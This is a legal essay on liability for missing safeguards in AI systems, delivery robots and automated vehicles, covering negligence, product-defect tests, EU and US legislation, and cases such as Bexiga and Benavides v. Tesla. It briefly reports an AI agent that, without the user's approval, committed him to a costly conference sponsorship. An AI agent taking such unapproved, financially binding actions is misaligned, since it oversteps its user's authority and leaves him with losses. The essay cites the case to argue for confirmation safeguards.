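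The type of standard matters too. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage AI risks. A certificate would show that the robot company had a process for considering safeguards, but it could have followed that process and still made a bad decision about the pedestrian-detection system. Naser (2025), in *The Engineer's Dilemma*, notes that courts may also treat professional bodies' manuals and white papers as signs of good practice. These could be more useful than a management standard if they describe how to test a particular kind of model.

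Legislatures can give standards more force than courts do. Texas law presumes that a car maker is not liable for a design that met the relevant federal safety standard, but the plaintiff can rebut this by showing that the standard did not adequately protect the public. Hyperdimensional suggests a stronger rule for AI that would effectively protect developers from lawsuits if they met industry best practices. A start-up with a better idea could ignore those practices and rely on its insurance. This rule would make liability more predictable, but if the companies wrote the best practices themselves, it would largely undo *The T.J. Hooper*. The Texas rule is a better compromise because it lets plaintiffs argue that the standard was too weak.

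### Breaking a safety statute

A statute can replace the jury's judgment about reasonable care with a definite rule. Under negligence per se, breaking a safety law counts as a breach of the duty of care if the legislature meant the law to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm she suffered. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by law was negligence in itself. If a city required pavement robots to have an emergency stop, a pedestrian hit by a robot without one could make the same argument.

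Breaking a statute does not always make someone negligent. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), the same court excused two people who had walked on the wrong side of a road, because traffic was much heavier on the side the law required. In some states, breaking a statute is only evidence of negligence.

The statute must also be logically connected to the carelessness. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient sued a man who had treated her without a medical licence. The court held that the missing licence did not show that he had treated her carelessly. Likewise, if the robot company forgot to renew its permit, that would not prove that its brakes were bad.

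Breaking a statute hurts a company's defense against a negligence claim much more than obeying one helps it. A statute normally sets a minimum, and a prudent company may have to do more. If the city required only a bell, the company could still be negligent for leaving out the brakes.

### State AI laws and federal preemption

Three states have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and limit severe risks. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*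 (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

These laws will probably not give many injured people a claim of negligence per se. They apply to large AI developers, so they would not cover the robot company. SB 53 is mainly about catastrophes, and a court could easily find that the legislature did not have harm to an individual suicidal user in mind. A duty to publish a framework is also different from a duty to install a safeguard. A developer that published its framework a month late would be in much the same position as the unlicensed man in *Brown v. Shyne*. And since developers largely decide what their frameworks promise, there may be no fixed rule for a court to apply. Hurwitz and Lu find that such flexible requirements tend to inform a court's view of reasonable care without defining it.

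The frameworks could be more useful as evidence. If a developer writes that its models might help someone attack a power station, and that it will test for this before every release, the developer cannot easily claim later that the danger was unforeseeable or the test impractical. Incident reports could show when the developer learned of a problem, and an auditor's report might show that someone had told the developer what to fix.

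A company's failure to follow its own safety rules can be evidence of negligence, even when no law required those rules. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), a lorry without a working reversing alarm backed over a police officer and killed him. The company's own policy called for the alarm. Massachusetts's highest court allowed the policy as evidence and upheld the company's conviction for homicide. Courts are more cautious about holding that a policy creates a legal duty by itself. To establish a duty, the plaintiff usually has to show that somebody relied on the company's promise to follow the policy or that the company's conduct increased the risk.

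This gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible. It is much harder for a plaintiff to show that a company broke its framework if the framework promises "appropriate testing" than if it lists the tests. Audits may help if the auditor can criticise the framework for being vague as well as check whether the company followed it.

Federal law could change all this, because it can override, or preempt, state law. Congress may do so expressly, or a court may find that a state rule conflicts with a federal one. Two US Supreme Court cases about missing safeguards show how fine the distinction can be:

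- **Airbags:** In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her car had no airbag. Federal rules at the time deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. The Court blocked the lawsuit because it would have taken away that choice.
- **Propeller guards:** In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued over the death of his wife, whom a boat's propeller had struck. The Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards and decided against it. The Court let the lawsuit proceed, because declining to require a guard was not the same as deciding that the states could not.

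An AI developer would therefore have to show that Congress or a federal agency had ruled out state liability or deliberately left the choice of safeguard to developers, not merely that no federal rule on chatbots exists. A federal law might also override the state framework laws but leave negligence claims intact. Plaintiffs would then lose a source of evidence but could still sue.

### Two proposals for AI systems

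If standards are immature and statutes say little about particular safeguards, courts need some other way to judge whether an AI developer took reasonable care. Two proposals from 2026 would have courts look mainly at the safety features built into the system. No court has adopted either as a test.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) is about AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. In one example, from the New York Times, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He could not pay, and eventually gave the organisers nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

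Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard would require four things of such a system:

1. **Confirmation:** Before doing anything irreversible, expensive, legally significant or likely to affect other people, the agent describes the action and asks the user to approve it.
2. **Honesty about uncertainty:** When it gives advice that someone may rely on, it shows its sources and how confident it is.
3. **Regular checks:** During a long task, the system checks that it is still pursuing what the user asked for.
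4. **Records:** The company keeps logs of instructions, actions and approvals that nobody can secretly alter.

The Davos agent would have failed the first requirement. Some coding agents already ask before they run commands or use the network, but Yao points out that these checks are designed around technical risks. An agent could therefore need permission to edit a file but not to sign a contract.

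This standard is attractive because a court can check whether it was met. A judge who cannot tell whether a neural network is well designed can still see whether the agent requested confirmation before agreeing to a $31,000 sponsorship. But a feature can be present and do little good. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without reading, and that displays of uncertainty may overwhelm people. Nobody has yet tested whether the four requirements reduce harm. A court that only checked whether they were met would also skip the Hand formula's central comparison, between the burden of adding each feature and the harm it would prevent.

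The standard suits some systems better than others. A delivery robot, for example, cannot wait for its owner's approval before it brakes. The Davos case would also fit poorly as a negligence claim, because the man lost only money and courts usually leave such losses to contract law.

Mukherjee and Chang would keep the Hand formula and get some of its numbers from the AI system itself. Their framework, "Operational Agency", treats what a system is built to achieve as evidence of the intentions of the people behind it, what it can predict as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safety features as evidence of their care. The burden of precaution (B) is the cost of better safety features, such as stronger filters or human oversight. The probability of harm (P) and the size of the loss (L) come partly from the system's own risk scores and warnings.

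Suppose the robots' software records its estimate of the chance that each object ahead is a person, and that 2,000 times in a month a robot kept going at full speed when that estimate was 30 per cent or more. The company would struggle to call the danger unforeseeable, and an engineer could estimate P much better from these records than from the fact that 100 robots had had no accidents.

The main weakness of using a risk score in the formula is that the score is not the probability of an injury. If there is a 30 per cent chance that an object is a person, the chance of hurting someone is lower, since most people step aside. A chatbot filter's score of 0.9 for self-harm shows only that the message resembles others on that subject. Somebody would have to compare the scores with what actually happened before putting them into the formula.

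Mukherjee and Chang also suggest that developers should be held responsible for risks described in their training data. This goes too far if courts take it literally. A large language model is trained on much of the public internet, which describes nearly every danger, so almost no risk would count as unforeseeable.

Using a company's logs against it could also lead companies to keep fewer of them. Yao's proposal partly addresses this problem. If records under the company's control are missing or incomplete, the court could assume that they would have hurt the company's case, or make the company prove that it was not at fault. The two proposals would work better together, because Yao's rule would give companies a reason to keep the evidence that Mukherjee and Chang want to use.

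### Whether the safeguard would have worked

A plaintiff must prove that the company should have fitted a safeguard and that the safeguard would probably have prevented her injury. Mukherjee and Chang leave this question of causation outside their framework, and Choi expects it to be difficult when a developer argues that further safety measures would have made no difference.

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van, half a metre in front of a delivery robot travelling at six kilometres an hour. The company was negligent to leave out a pedestrian-detection system, but the robot would have hit the child even with one. The system would have taken a fifth of a second to detect her and another half second to brake the robot to a halt, by which time the robot would have travelled about 75 centimetres. Her lawyer could still argue that the system would have slowed the robot and made the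 impact less severe.

In *The T.J. Hooper*, causation was fairly easy to show. Other tugs had picked up the forecasts and taken shelter, which was good evidence that the two captains would have done the same if they had had a radio.

Where no such comparison exists, a plaintiff may have to rely on statistics. In the original example, the pedestrian-detection system would have saved two of the three people the robots injured. If nobody can tell which two, each has a two in three chance of being one of them. Because that is more likely than not, all three might win, even though the system would have saved only two. Many courts, however, also want evidence about the particular accident.

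Now suppose a cheaper system costs $100 a robot, or $500,000 in all, and would have saved one of the three. Under the Hand formula, the company should have fitted it, because it would have prevented a $1.5 million loss. But each victim has only a one in three chance of being the person it would have saved. If the statistics were the only evidence, all three would lose their cases, and the company would pay nothing for a plainly unreasonable decision. Some states let patients collect partial damages when a doctor's negligence reduced their chance of recovery, but courts have mostly limited that rule to medical cases.

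The company may also argue that the AI system's unpredictable behaviour broke the causal link between the company's carelessness and the injury. Choi finds this unconvincing, because a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls can foresee the general kind of harm even if it cannot foresee the details. California has largely ruled out the argument through AB 316, which, as Yao explains, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself. The plaintiff must still prove that the missing safeguard would have helped.

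Good records now make it easier to show whether a safeguard would have prevented the harm a machine caused. If a robot saved its sensor data, engineers can replay the accident in a simulator with the detection system switched on and see whether the robot stops in time. They can also replay a chatbot conversation with a filter in place and see whether the chatbot would have offered a crisis line number. This wouldn't show what the user would have done next, so a family suing over a suicide would need other evidence, such as testimony from an expert on how suicidal people respond to an offer of help.

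## When a missing safeguard makes a product defective

In a product liability case, the pedestrian with the broken leg has to show what is wrong with the robot. The pedestrian doesn't have to prove that the company acted wrongly, so the jury doesn't need to know which engineer left out the contact sensor or whether a manager overruled her.

Under a model jury instruction from New Jersey Courts, jurors assume that the manufacturer knew the accident could happen as it did, then decide whether designing and selling the product that way was still reasonably careful. The manufacturer therefore cannot defend itself by saying that nobody foresaw the danger. This matters for AI developers because they often discover how a system fails only after releasing it. Many other states count only risks that the manufacturer could have foreseen.

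The pedestrian cannot bring this kind of claim against the robot's designer, who is an employee, not the seller. In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* (DiFiore, 2019), New York's highest court gave the usual reasons for holding the manufacturer liable. The manufacturer knows best whether its product is safe, liability encourages it to design safer products, and it can spread the cost over everything it sells. None of these reasons depends on showing that a particular engineer was at fault, which can be hard when several hundred people have worked on a model.

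### The tests for a defective design

American courts mainly use two tests. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most people would expect a delivery robot to stop when it bumps into them, so a robot that keeps pushing probably fails the test.

The consumer expectations test works badly for obvious dangers and for complicated products. A factory press that looks as if it could crush a hand is as dangerous as a consumer would expect, so it can pass the test even without a guard. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases in which people know from everyday experience how safe a design should be. Most people would expect a chatbot not to encourage suicide, but few could say how reliably it should recognise a suicidal user who claims to be writing a novel.

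Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh the dangers of a design against its usefulness and cost. DiFiore lists seven factors that New York juries consider:

1. how useful the product is to the public and to the user
2. how likely it is to injure someone
3. whether a safer design was available
4. whether a safer version would still work and be reasonably priced
5. whether the plaintiff could have avoided the injury by being careful
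6. how aware of the danger the plaintiff was
7. whether the manufacturer could spread the cost of a safer design

This is close to the Hand formula from the previous section, although that formula has no counterpart to the last factor. California law is more favourable to the plaintiff. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once she shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

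The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute published in 1998, requires proof in most design-defect claims that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Many states follow this rule or a similar one. Connecticut's Supreme Court rejected it in *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool Co.* (1997), partly because some products may be unreasonably dangerous even though nobody knows how to make them safer.

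The pedestrian can meet this requirement with the contact sensor, which was cheap and already existed when the company sold the robot.

An expert who testifies that a chatbot's developer should have trained the model better has not described an alternative design. Suppose another expert adds a self-harm filter to the same model, runs 5,000 test conversations with and without it, and finds that the filter reduces dangerous answers from 11 to 2 but interrupts 40 harmless conversations. The jury can then compare two designs. Requiring an alternative design therefore makes it easier to sue over a missing filter than over poor training, even if better training would have prevented more harm.

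### The punch press

The New Jersey Supreme Court's decision in *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp.* (Proctor, 1972) comes closest of any American case to creating a duty to build safeguards. John Bexiga, an 18-year-old high school student, worked nights in a factory. In June 1966 his foreman put him on a ten-ton punch press he had never used. About once every ten seconds, he placed a metal disc under the ram by hand and pressed a foot pedal. After roughly 270 discs, he reached back to straighten one just as his foot came down. The ram crushed his right hand, and he lost fingers.

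Havir had sold the press with no safety device except a guard over the flywheel. Andrew Gass, a mechanical engineer who testified for Bexiga, described two devices that the industry already knew about. One was a gate to keep hands away from the ram. The other was a pair of buttons, spaced so that the operator needed both hands to start the machine.

Press manufacturers customarily left safety devices to the buyer, who knew what the press would be used to make. State law also required factory owners to guard their presses. The trial court dismissed the claim, and an appeals court agreed.

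The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It accepted that a manufacturer could not sensibly fit gates for every job a press might do. But Gass had testified that the buttons suited every job, that manufacturers generally fitted them to larger presses, and that buyers "almost never" added safety devices themselves. Proctor wrote that the public interest barred a manufacturer from leaving safety to "the haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser" when it could feasibly fit the device. If a machine without a protective device creates an unreasonable risk, the jury may find it defective unless adding one would make the machine unusable for its intended purposes.

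Nor could Havir blame Bexiga for having his hand under the ram, because the buttons were meant to prevent exactly that accident.

The court sent the case back for a new trial without deciding whether Havir had to pay. A manufacturer that left out a feasible safety device could no longer rely on its customers to add it, though the court did not order manufacturers to fit such devices.

### The school bus

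New York's highest court was more willing to let the buyer choose in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999). A school bus reversed into Concetta Scarangella, another driver, in the bus company's yard and severely injured her. Thomas Built Buses had offered an alarm that would sound whenever the bus reversed. The bus company's president, who had worked there for more than thirty years, turned it down because "it screams". The yard was in a residential neighbourhood where people had already complained about noise. He told drivers to sound the horn instead.

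The court held that a manufacturer is not strictly liable for selling a safety device as an option if three conditions are met:

1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and knows that the device is available.
2. In some normal circumstances, the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the device.
3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without the device for the use it has in mind.

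The buyer is then better placed than the manufacturer to decide. This is largely compatible with *Bexiga*, because the alarm had a drawback in that yard, whereas the two buttons suited every normal job. Havir would also have had trouble meeting the first condition, because its manual mentioned no device to protect the operator's hands.

The weakness of the New York rule is that the person who refuses the safeguard may not be the person who gets hurt. An earlier New York decision had dismissed a claim by an experienced motorcycle racer whose bike lacked optional crash bars. He had taken the bars off a previous bike, so he had a good idea of the risk. Scarangella, however, had no say in whether the buses had alarms. DiFiore later conceded that the manufacturer had escaped liability even though there was no evidence the other driver had sounded the horn.

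The *Fasolas* case extended the rule to companies that rent out machines. Elias Fasolas rented a small loader for two days, and a tree came through its open cab and crushed him. The manufacturer sold a plastic door for $800 to $1,000, but the rental company had not bought one for this machine, which cost about $22,000. A jury awarded $1 million, but the Court of Appeals ordered a new trial against the manufacturer and its distributor because a rental company might know its customers well enough to decide which safety features they needed.

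### Safety settings that the customer controls

Suppose an AI developer sells businesses a chatbot with a self-harm filter that is off by default. A tutoring company never turns it on. One of its pupils, a fifteen-year-old girl, asks the chatbot how many tablets would be fatal and gets an answer.

If the chatbot counts as a product, her family has a good argument under *Bexiga*. The developer could have shipped it with the filter on, and it could still have taught algebra. A hospital that trained staff in treating overdoses might need to turn the filter off, but Proctor addressed a similar problem when he noted that, even if the two buttons got in the way of some unusual job, no evidence showed that the buyer could not disconnect them for it. *Bexiga* therefore supports making the safe setting the default, but not forbidding customers from changing it.

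In New York, the developer would rely on *Scarangella*. It would first have to show that the tutoring company knew about the filter, and a line in the technical documentation might not be enough. In a 2021 New York appeal, a truck buyer testified that he "didn't know" he could have bought a reversing alarm, so whether he knew about the option was in dispute.

The second condition is easier to meet because a business that uses the chatbot to sort invoices hardly needs the filter. The third is harder because the developer has the test results, and the tutoring company may have no idea how often the unfiltered model gives dangerous answers. The bus company's president, by contrast, could listen to the alarm and walk around the yard. The developer may also replace the model six months later, and the customer's decision would then concern a system that no longer exists.

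*Fasolas* helps the developer somewhat, because the developer's customer can be an informed buyer even though members of the public use the product. But the rental company's staff testified that they asked people what they planned to do with the loader and refused unsuitable jobs. A website that lets anyone sign up does no such screening.

A filter that customers routinely turn off may not protect the developer either. PastPaperHero's *Cepeda v. Cumberland Eng'g Co* summarises a 1978 New Jersey case about a machine with a removable guard. If people must keep removing a guard to do normal work, the manufacturer can foresee that they will run the machine without it, and may need to add an interlock. By the same reasoning, a developer whose filter blocks too many innocent questions may need to build a more accurate one, or prevent customers from turning it off for children's accounts.

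### Whether software is a product

The delivery robot is plainly a product, and the software inside it is part of that product. Software that a company sells separately or runs on its own servers is harder to classify. The *Restatement (Third)* mostly limits products to tangible goods, but it includes other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them in a similar way.

One argument against treating software as a product is that it often delivers information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, because strict liability for ideas could discourage people from publishing them. A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom seems similar to the encyclopedia.

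Another argument is that online software is a service. *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* (McCarty, 2026) notes that software provided as a service has typically been less exposed to liability than products. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court decided that an algorithm for assessing whether defendants could safely be released before trial was not a product, partly because it was not distributed commercially and partly because it supplied information and recommendations.

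On the other side, the court in *Winter* compared aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products, to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product too. The reasons for product liability also apply to commercial software. A developer sells the same program to thousands of customers who cannot inspect it, and only the developer can redesign it. It would be strange if a company could avoid strict liability for a faulty safety check by selling it as a subscription.

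It may be better to assess a chatbot feature by feature than as one thing. In 2023, a federal judge in California did this with social media platforms in lawsuits over young people's addiction, and she compared parental controls to the child-resistant caps on medicine bottles. The approach works well for safeguards because a court can find that a missing age check or filter is a design defect without making the developer strictly liable for every sentence the chatbot writes. A federal court in Florida also let product liability claims over a chatbot go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a later section covers.

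If a court decides that a chatbot is not a product, the pupil's family can generally still sue for negligence.

### The European directive

The European Union has settled the question by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 8 December 2026 and covers software and AI. According to heise online's *Update for liability law*, both were often in a legal grey area in Germany before. Januschewsky (2026) writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the directive covers cloud services as well as installed programs, but not free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

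A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person does not have to propose an alternative design. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) explains that the manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that arise while it still controls the product. The manufacturer can therefore be liable for failing to supply a safety update. American design claims, by contrast, usually concern the product as it was when the manufacturer sold it.

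The directive covers injury, psychological harm, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The man whose agent agreed to a conference sponsorship he could not afford would therefore receive no compensation under the directive.

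The biggest change may be in how people prove their claims. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and to present it in an understandable form. It can also presume that the product was defective in several situations:

- **The manufacturer withholds evidence:** for example, it refuses to hand over the robot's sensor logs after a court has ordered it to.
- **The product breaks a mandatory safety rule:** from January 2027, this could include a robot without the emergency stop that EU machinery law requires, if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
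- **The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use:** the robot suddenly accelerates into a queue.
- **The case is too technical to prove:** despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulty, but can show that a defect is likely.

In the last situation, the court can presume causation too. It can also presume causation when a product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect. These presumptions would help the three robot victims in the previous section, who could not say which of them a detection system would have saved. The manufacturer can rebut a presumption with its own evidence.

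The manufacturer may have another defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The defence could matter a great deal for AI systems that fail in unexpected ways. Germany and the Netherlands are among the countries keeping it, while Finland excludes it.

The directive takes effect only through national laws, which are due by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three of the 27 member states, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, as finished. Twelve more had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany has since become at least the fourth to finish. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Januschewsky found that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. People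 injured in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older rules for a while.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over carelessly developed AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to revive such rules.

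### Bills in the US Congress

The AI LEAD Act would settle the question in the United States by classifying AI systems as products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley says that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and asks why AI should be different.

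According to PolicyRisk's *S2937*, people could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise, or selling a product that was dangerous when sold. Breaking a safety law would count as a defect. A business that used the system could be liable for misusing it or changing it without permission. However, Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that the business could ask to leave the lawsuit if the developer was available and solvent.

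The bill would limit a developer's strict liability when a customer has made a major unauthorised change. This limit probably would not help the developer in the tutoring example, because the tutoring company left the filter off through a setting the developer provided, which is hard to call an unauthorised change.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Barnes & Thornburg raises the narrower problem that the bill would allow lawsuits over harm that happened before it became law. A developer cannot go back and add a safeguard to a system it sold two years ago, so this part of the bill would compensate victims without preventing their injuries.

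Senators Peter Welch and Angus King also became cosponsors in March 2026, but Longterm Wiki's *S.2937* still lists the bill as proposed. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would do nearly the opposite. It would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers have published certain information about those systems. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from June, shows only one AI bill that had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images shared without consent.

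### The engineer's part in a product case

Product liability may seem to make the engineer's professional duty redundant. The company has the money and controls the design, and an injured person can win a lawsuit without mentioning a code of ethics. When a safeguard is cheap and the injury it prevents is common, the prospect of paying damages probably influences a company more than the paramount clause does.

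But someone, usually an engineer, still has to show that the safeguard was feasible. Bexiga got his new trial largely because Gass could name a device, explain why it suited the press, and point to larger machines that already had it. Scarangella lost because she offered no specific evidence for her claim about the alarm. In *Fasolas*, the plaintiff's expert admitted that no standard, publication or other expert supported his view that loaders sold to rental companies needed the door.

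The company's own engineers can provide even better evidence. If the robot's designer tested a contact sensor and recorded that it worked, the company will struggle to argue that the sensor was impractical. In Europe, a court may order the company to disclose those records. Reed Smith warns that many member states do not protect a company's communications with its own lawyers.

Internal warnings can also make a case much more expensive. American juries may award punitive damages on top of compensation for especially bad conduct, but a design defect alone is not enough. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, the Pinto case, the California court required conscious disregard for other people's safety. Harley Copp, a former Ford engineer who had overseen crash testing, testified that senior managers had gone ahead with the car knowing that its fuel tank was vulnerable. There was evidence that changes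 costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank much safer. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million.

The pedestrian could therefore recover more if the robot's designer had written to her manager about the missing sensor than if nobody at the company had thought of it. This gives the company a reason to listen to the designer, but also a reason to tell her not to put such warnings in writing. Product liability law does not require her to write the memo, though NSPE's rule on notifying an employer comes close.

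## Court cases over automated vehicles and machines

Most lawsuits over automated vehicles settle before trial, so there are few verdicts. The two most useful are *Bookout v. Toyota*, about software that controlled a car's throttle, and *Benavides v. Tesla*, about a driver-assistance system. After a pedestrian's death in Arizona, accident investigators examined the missing safeguards in detail, but no court did.

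### *Bookout v. Toyota*

In September 2007, Jean Bookout, 76, was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Toyota Camry when the car sped down the exit ramp and crashed. The crash seriously injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz.

The Camry used sensors and a computer, instead of a cable, to link the accelerator pedal to the engine. The sensors measured the pedal's position, and the computer set how far to open the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. A software fault could make the car accelerate with nobody's foot on the pedal. The car therefore needed a fail-safe to detect the fault and close the throttle, and the plaintiffs argued that Toyota's fail-safes could not be relied on to do this.

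The plaintiffs' two software experts were Philip Koopman, an engineering professor, and Michael Barr, whose firm had studied Toyota's source code. The car's computer ran 24 programs, called tasks, all of which were supposed to run whenever the car was on. Barr concluded that one flipped bit in the wrong part of the memory could kill a task. In one test, the death of a task left the throttle stuck open for thirty seconds, and the car passed 90 miles an hour without any fail-safe acting.

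The experts' most important criticism was that the fail-safes were not independent of the software they were meant to check. According to Safety Research & Strategies' (2013) summary of their evidence, if a task stopped running, the fail-safes could stop working too. Some checks ran inside the same task that controlled the throttle, so a single fault could open the throttle and remove the protection against it. AECL made much the same mistake when it replaced the Therac-25's separate interlocks with software.

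Toyota could point out that NASA had studied its throttle software for the US road safety regulator and found no defect that explained drivers' complaints. In the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr answered that NASA had never ruled out software as a cause, and that his team had found the kind of malfunction NASA was looking for.

Toyota's main defence was that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal, then realised her mistake and braked too late. The plaintiffs relied on 150 feet of skid marks, which Koopman (2014) says implied that the throttle was open while she was braking. Since Toyota accepted that she had braked at some point, the marks alone do not settle whether the engine was still pushing the car forward when she did, which was the question in dispute.

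Nobody could show that a bit had flipped in this Camry, because such a fault can vanish when the computer restarts. The jury had to infer the cause from the marks on the road, Bookout's account, and evidence that the software could fail in this way.

On 24 October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, half to Bookout and half to Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard for other people's rights, which allowed it to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled for an undisclosed amount before the jury could do so. A dozen jurors stayed to discuss the trial with the judge and the plaintiffs' lawyers, and one of the lawyers was convinced afterwards that they had been about to award punitive damages.

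Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed the experts' methods or the verdict. *Bookout* shows that a jury can attribute a crash to a software defect without proof of the exact bug that caused it, but it does not establish that the software caused other Toyota crashes.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that combined automatic steering with cruise control that kept a distance from the car ahead. McGee was supposed to watch the road throughout, but he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

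The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts on which the two sides agreed. Autopilot limited its cruise control to 45 miles an hour on this kind of road. McGee had pressed the accelerator, which suspended that limit but left the automatic steering on, and taken the car up to 62. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before the crash, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert. At 62 miles an hour a car covers about 46 metres in that time, so even a driver who saw the alert at once could hardly have stopped.

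McGee had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about eleven seconds' travel at that speed. He admitted that he would have seen the signs if he had looked up, and that he knew it was his job to stop.

### The three missing safeguards

Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Tesla should have built in three safeguards. The first was a geofence, a limit on where Autopilot would work. Tesla's manual told drivers to use the automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee turn it on along a mostly unlit two-lane county road.

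Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said that other carmakers were already using geofences, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025). She also told the jury that drivers had trouble accessing the warnings in Tesla's electronic manual. The manual probably helped the plaintiffs more than it helped Tesla, because it proved that the company knew which roads were unsuitable and because ISO ranks warnings last among protective measures.

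The second safeguard was better monitoring of the driver. Tesla judged attention by detecting the slight turning force of a hand on the wheel. A driver who ignored the car's warnings got a "strikeout", which turned Autopilot off until he put the car in park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, many less than ten minutes apart, and he often pulled over, reset the system and drove on. He had one strikeout on the trip that ended in the crash, and one more chime would have brought another.

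Tesla's records showed that the system had repeatedly caught the driver, but he had not changed his behaviour. One of the plaintiffs' experts said that a longer lockout after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculation, and Judge Beth Bloom left the question to the jury, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The plaintiffs also wanted a camera to monitor the driver instead of a check on the steering wheel, which some owners defeated with an orange or a water bottle.

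The third was automatic emergency braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. This was the plaintiffs' weakest point. Alan Moore, their other main expert, acknowledged he had never firmly concluded that the existing emergency brakes should have activated. Tesla said no car on sale in 2019 could have braked for an object like the Tahoe, which was parked off the road.

The experts also made damaging concessions about causation. They agreed that a geofence would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator, and that he might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The plaintiffs answered that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. He testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, and people may take their eyes off the road more readily when they believe the car is monitoring it.

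This is plausible, but nobody can test it by rerunning McGee's drive without Autopilot. The argument for a longer lockout is a little easier to test because the dates and times of his strikeouts are known. If Tesla had locked him out for the rest of any trip with a strikeout, Autopilot would have been off when he reached the junction. He might still have dropped his phone, but he would have known that he alone was steering.

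### Tesla's defence

In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee's recklessness alone caused the crash and that no car could have prevented it. It said that the Model S met or exceeded industry standards and that the plaintiffs' experts had never identified a comparable 2019 car with every feature they wanted.

Florida law tells jurors to consider the state of the art when the manufacturer made the car, so a braking system that nobody could yet build should not count against Tesla. But a design can be feasible even if no competitor sells all of its parts together. Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to track the driver's eyes. A jury could reasonably conclude that Tesla could have done both by 2019.

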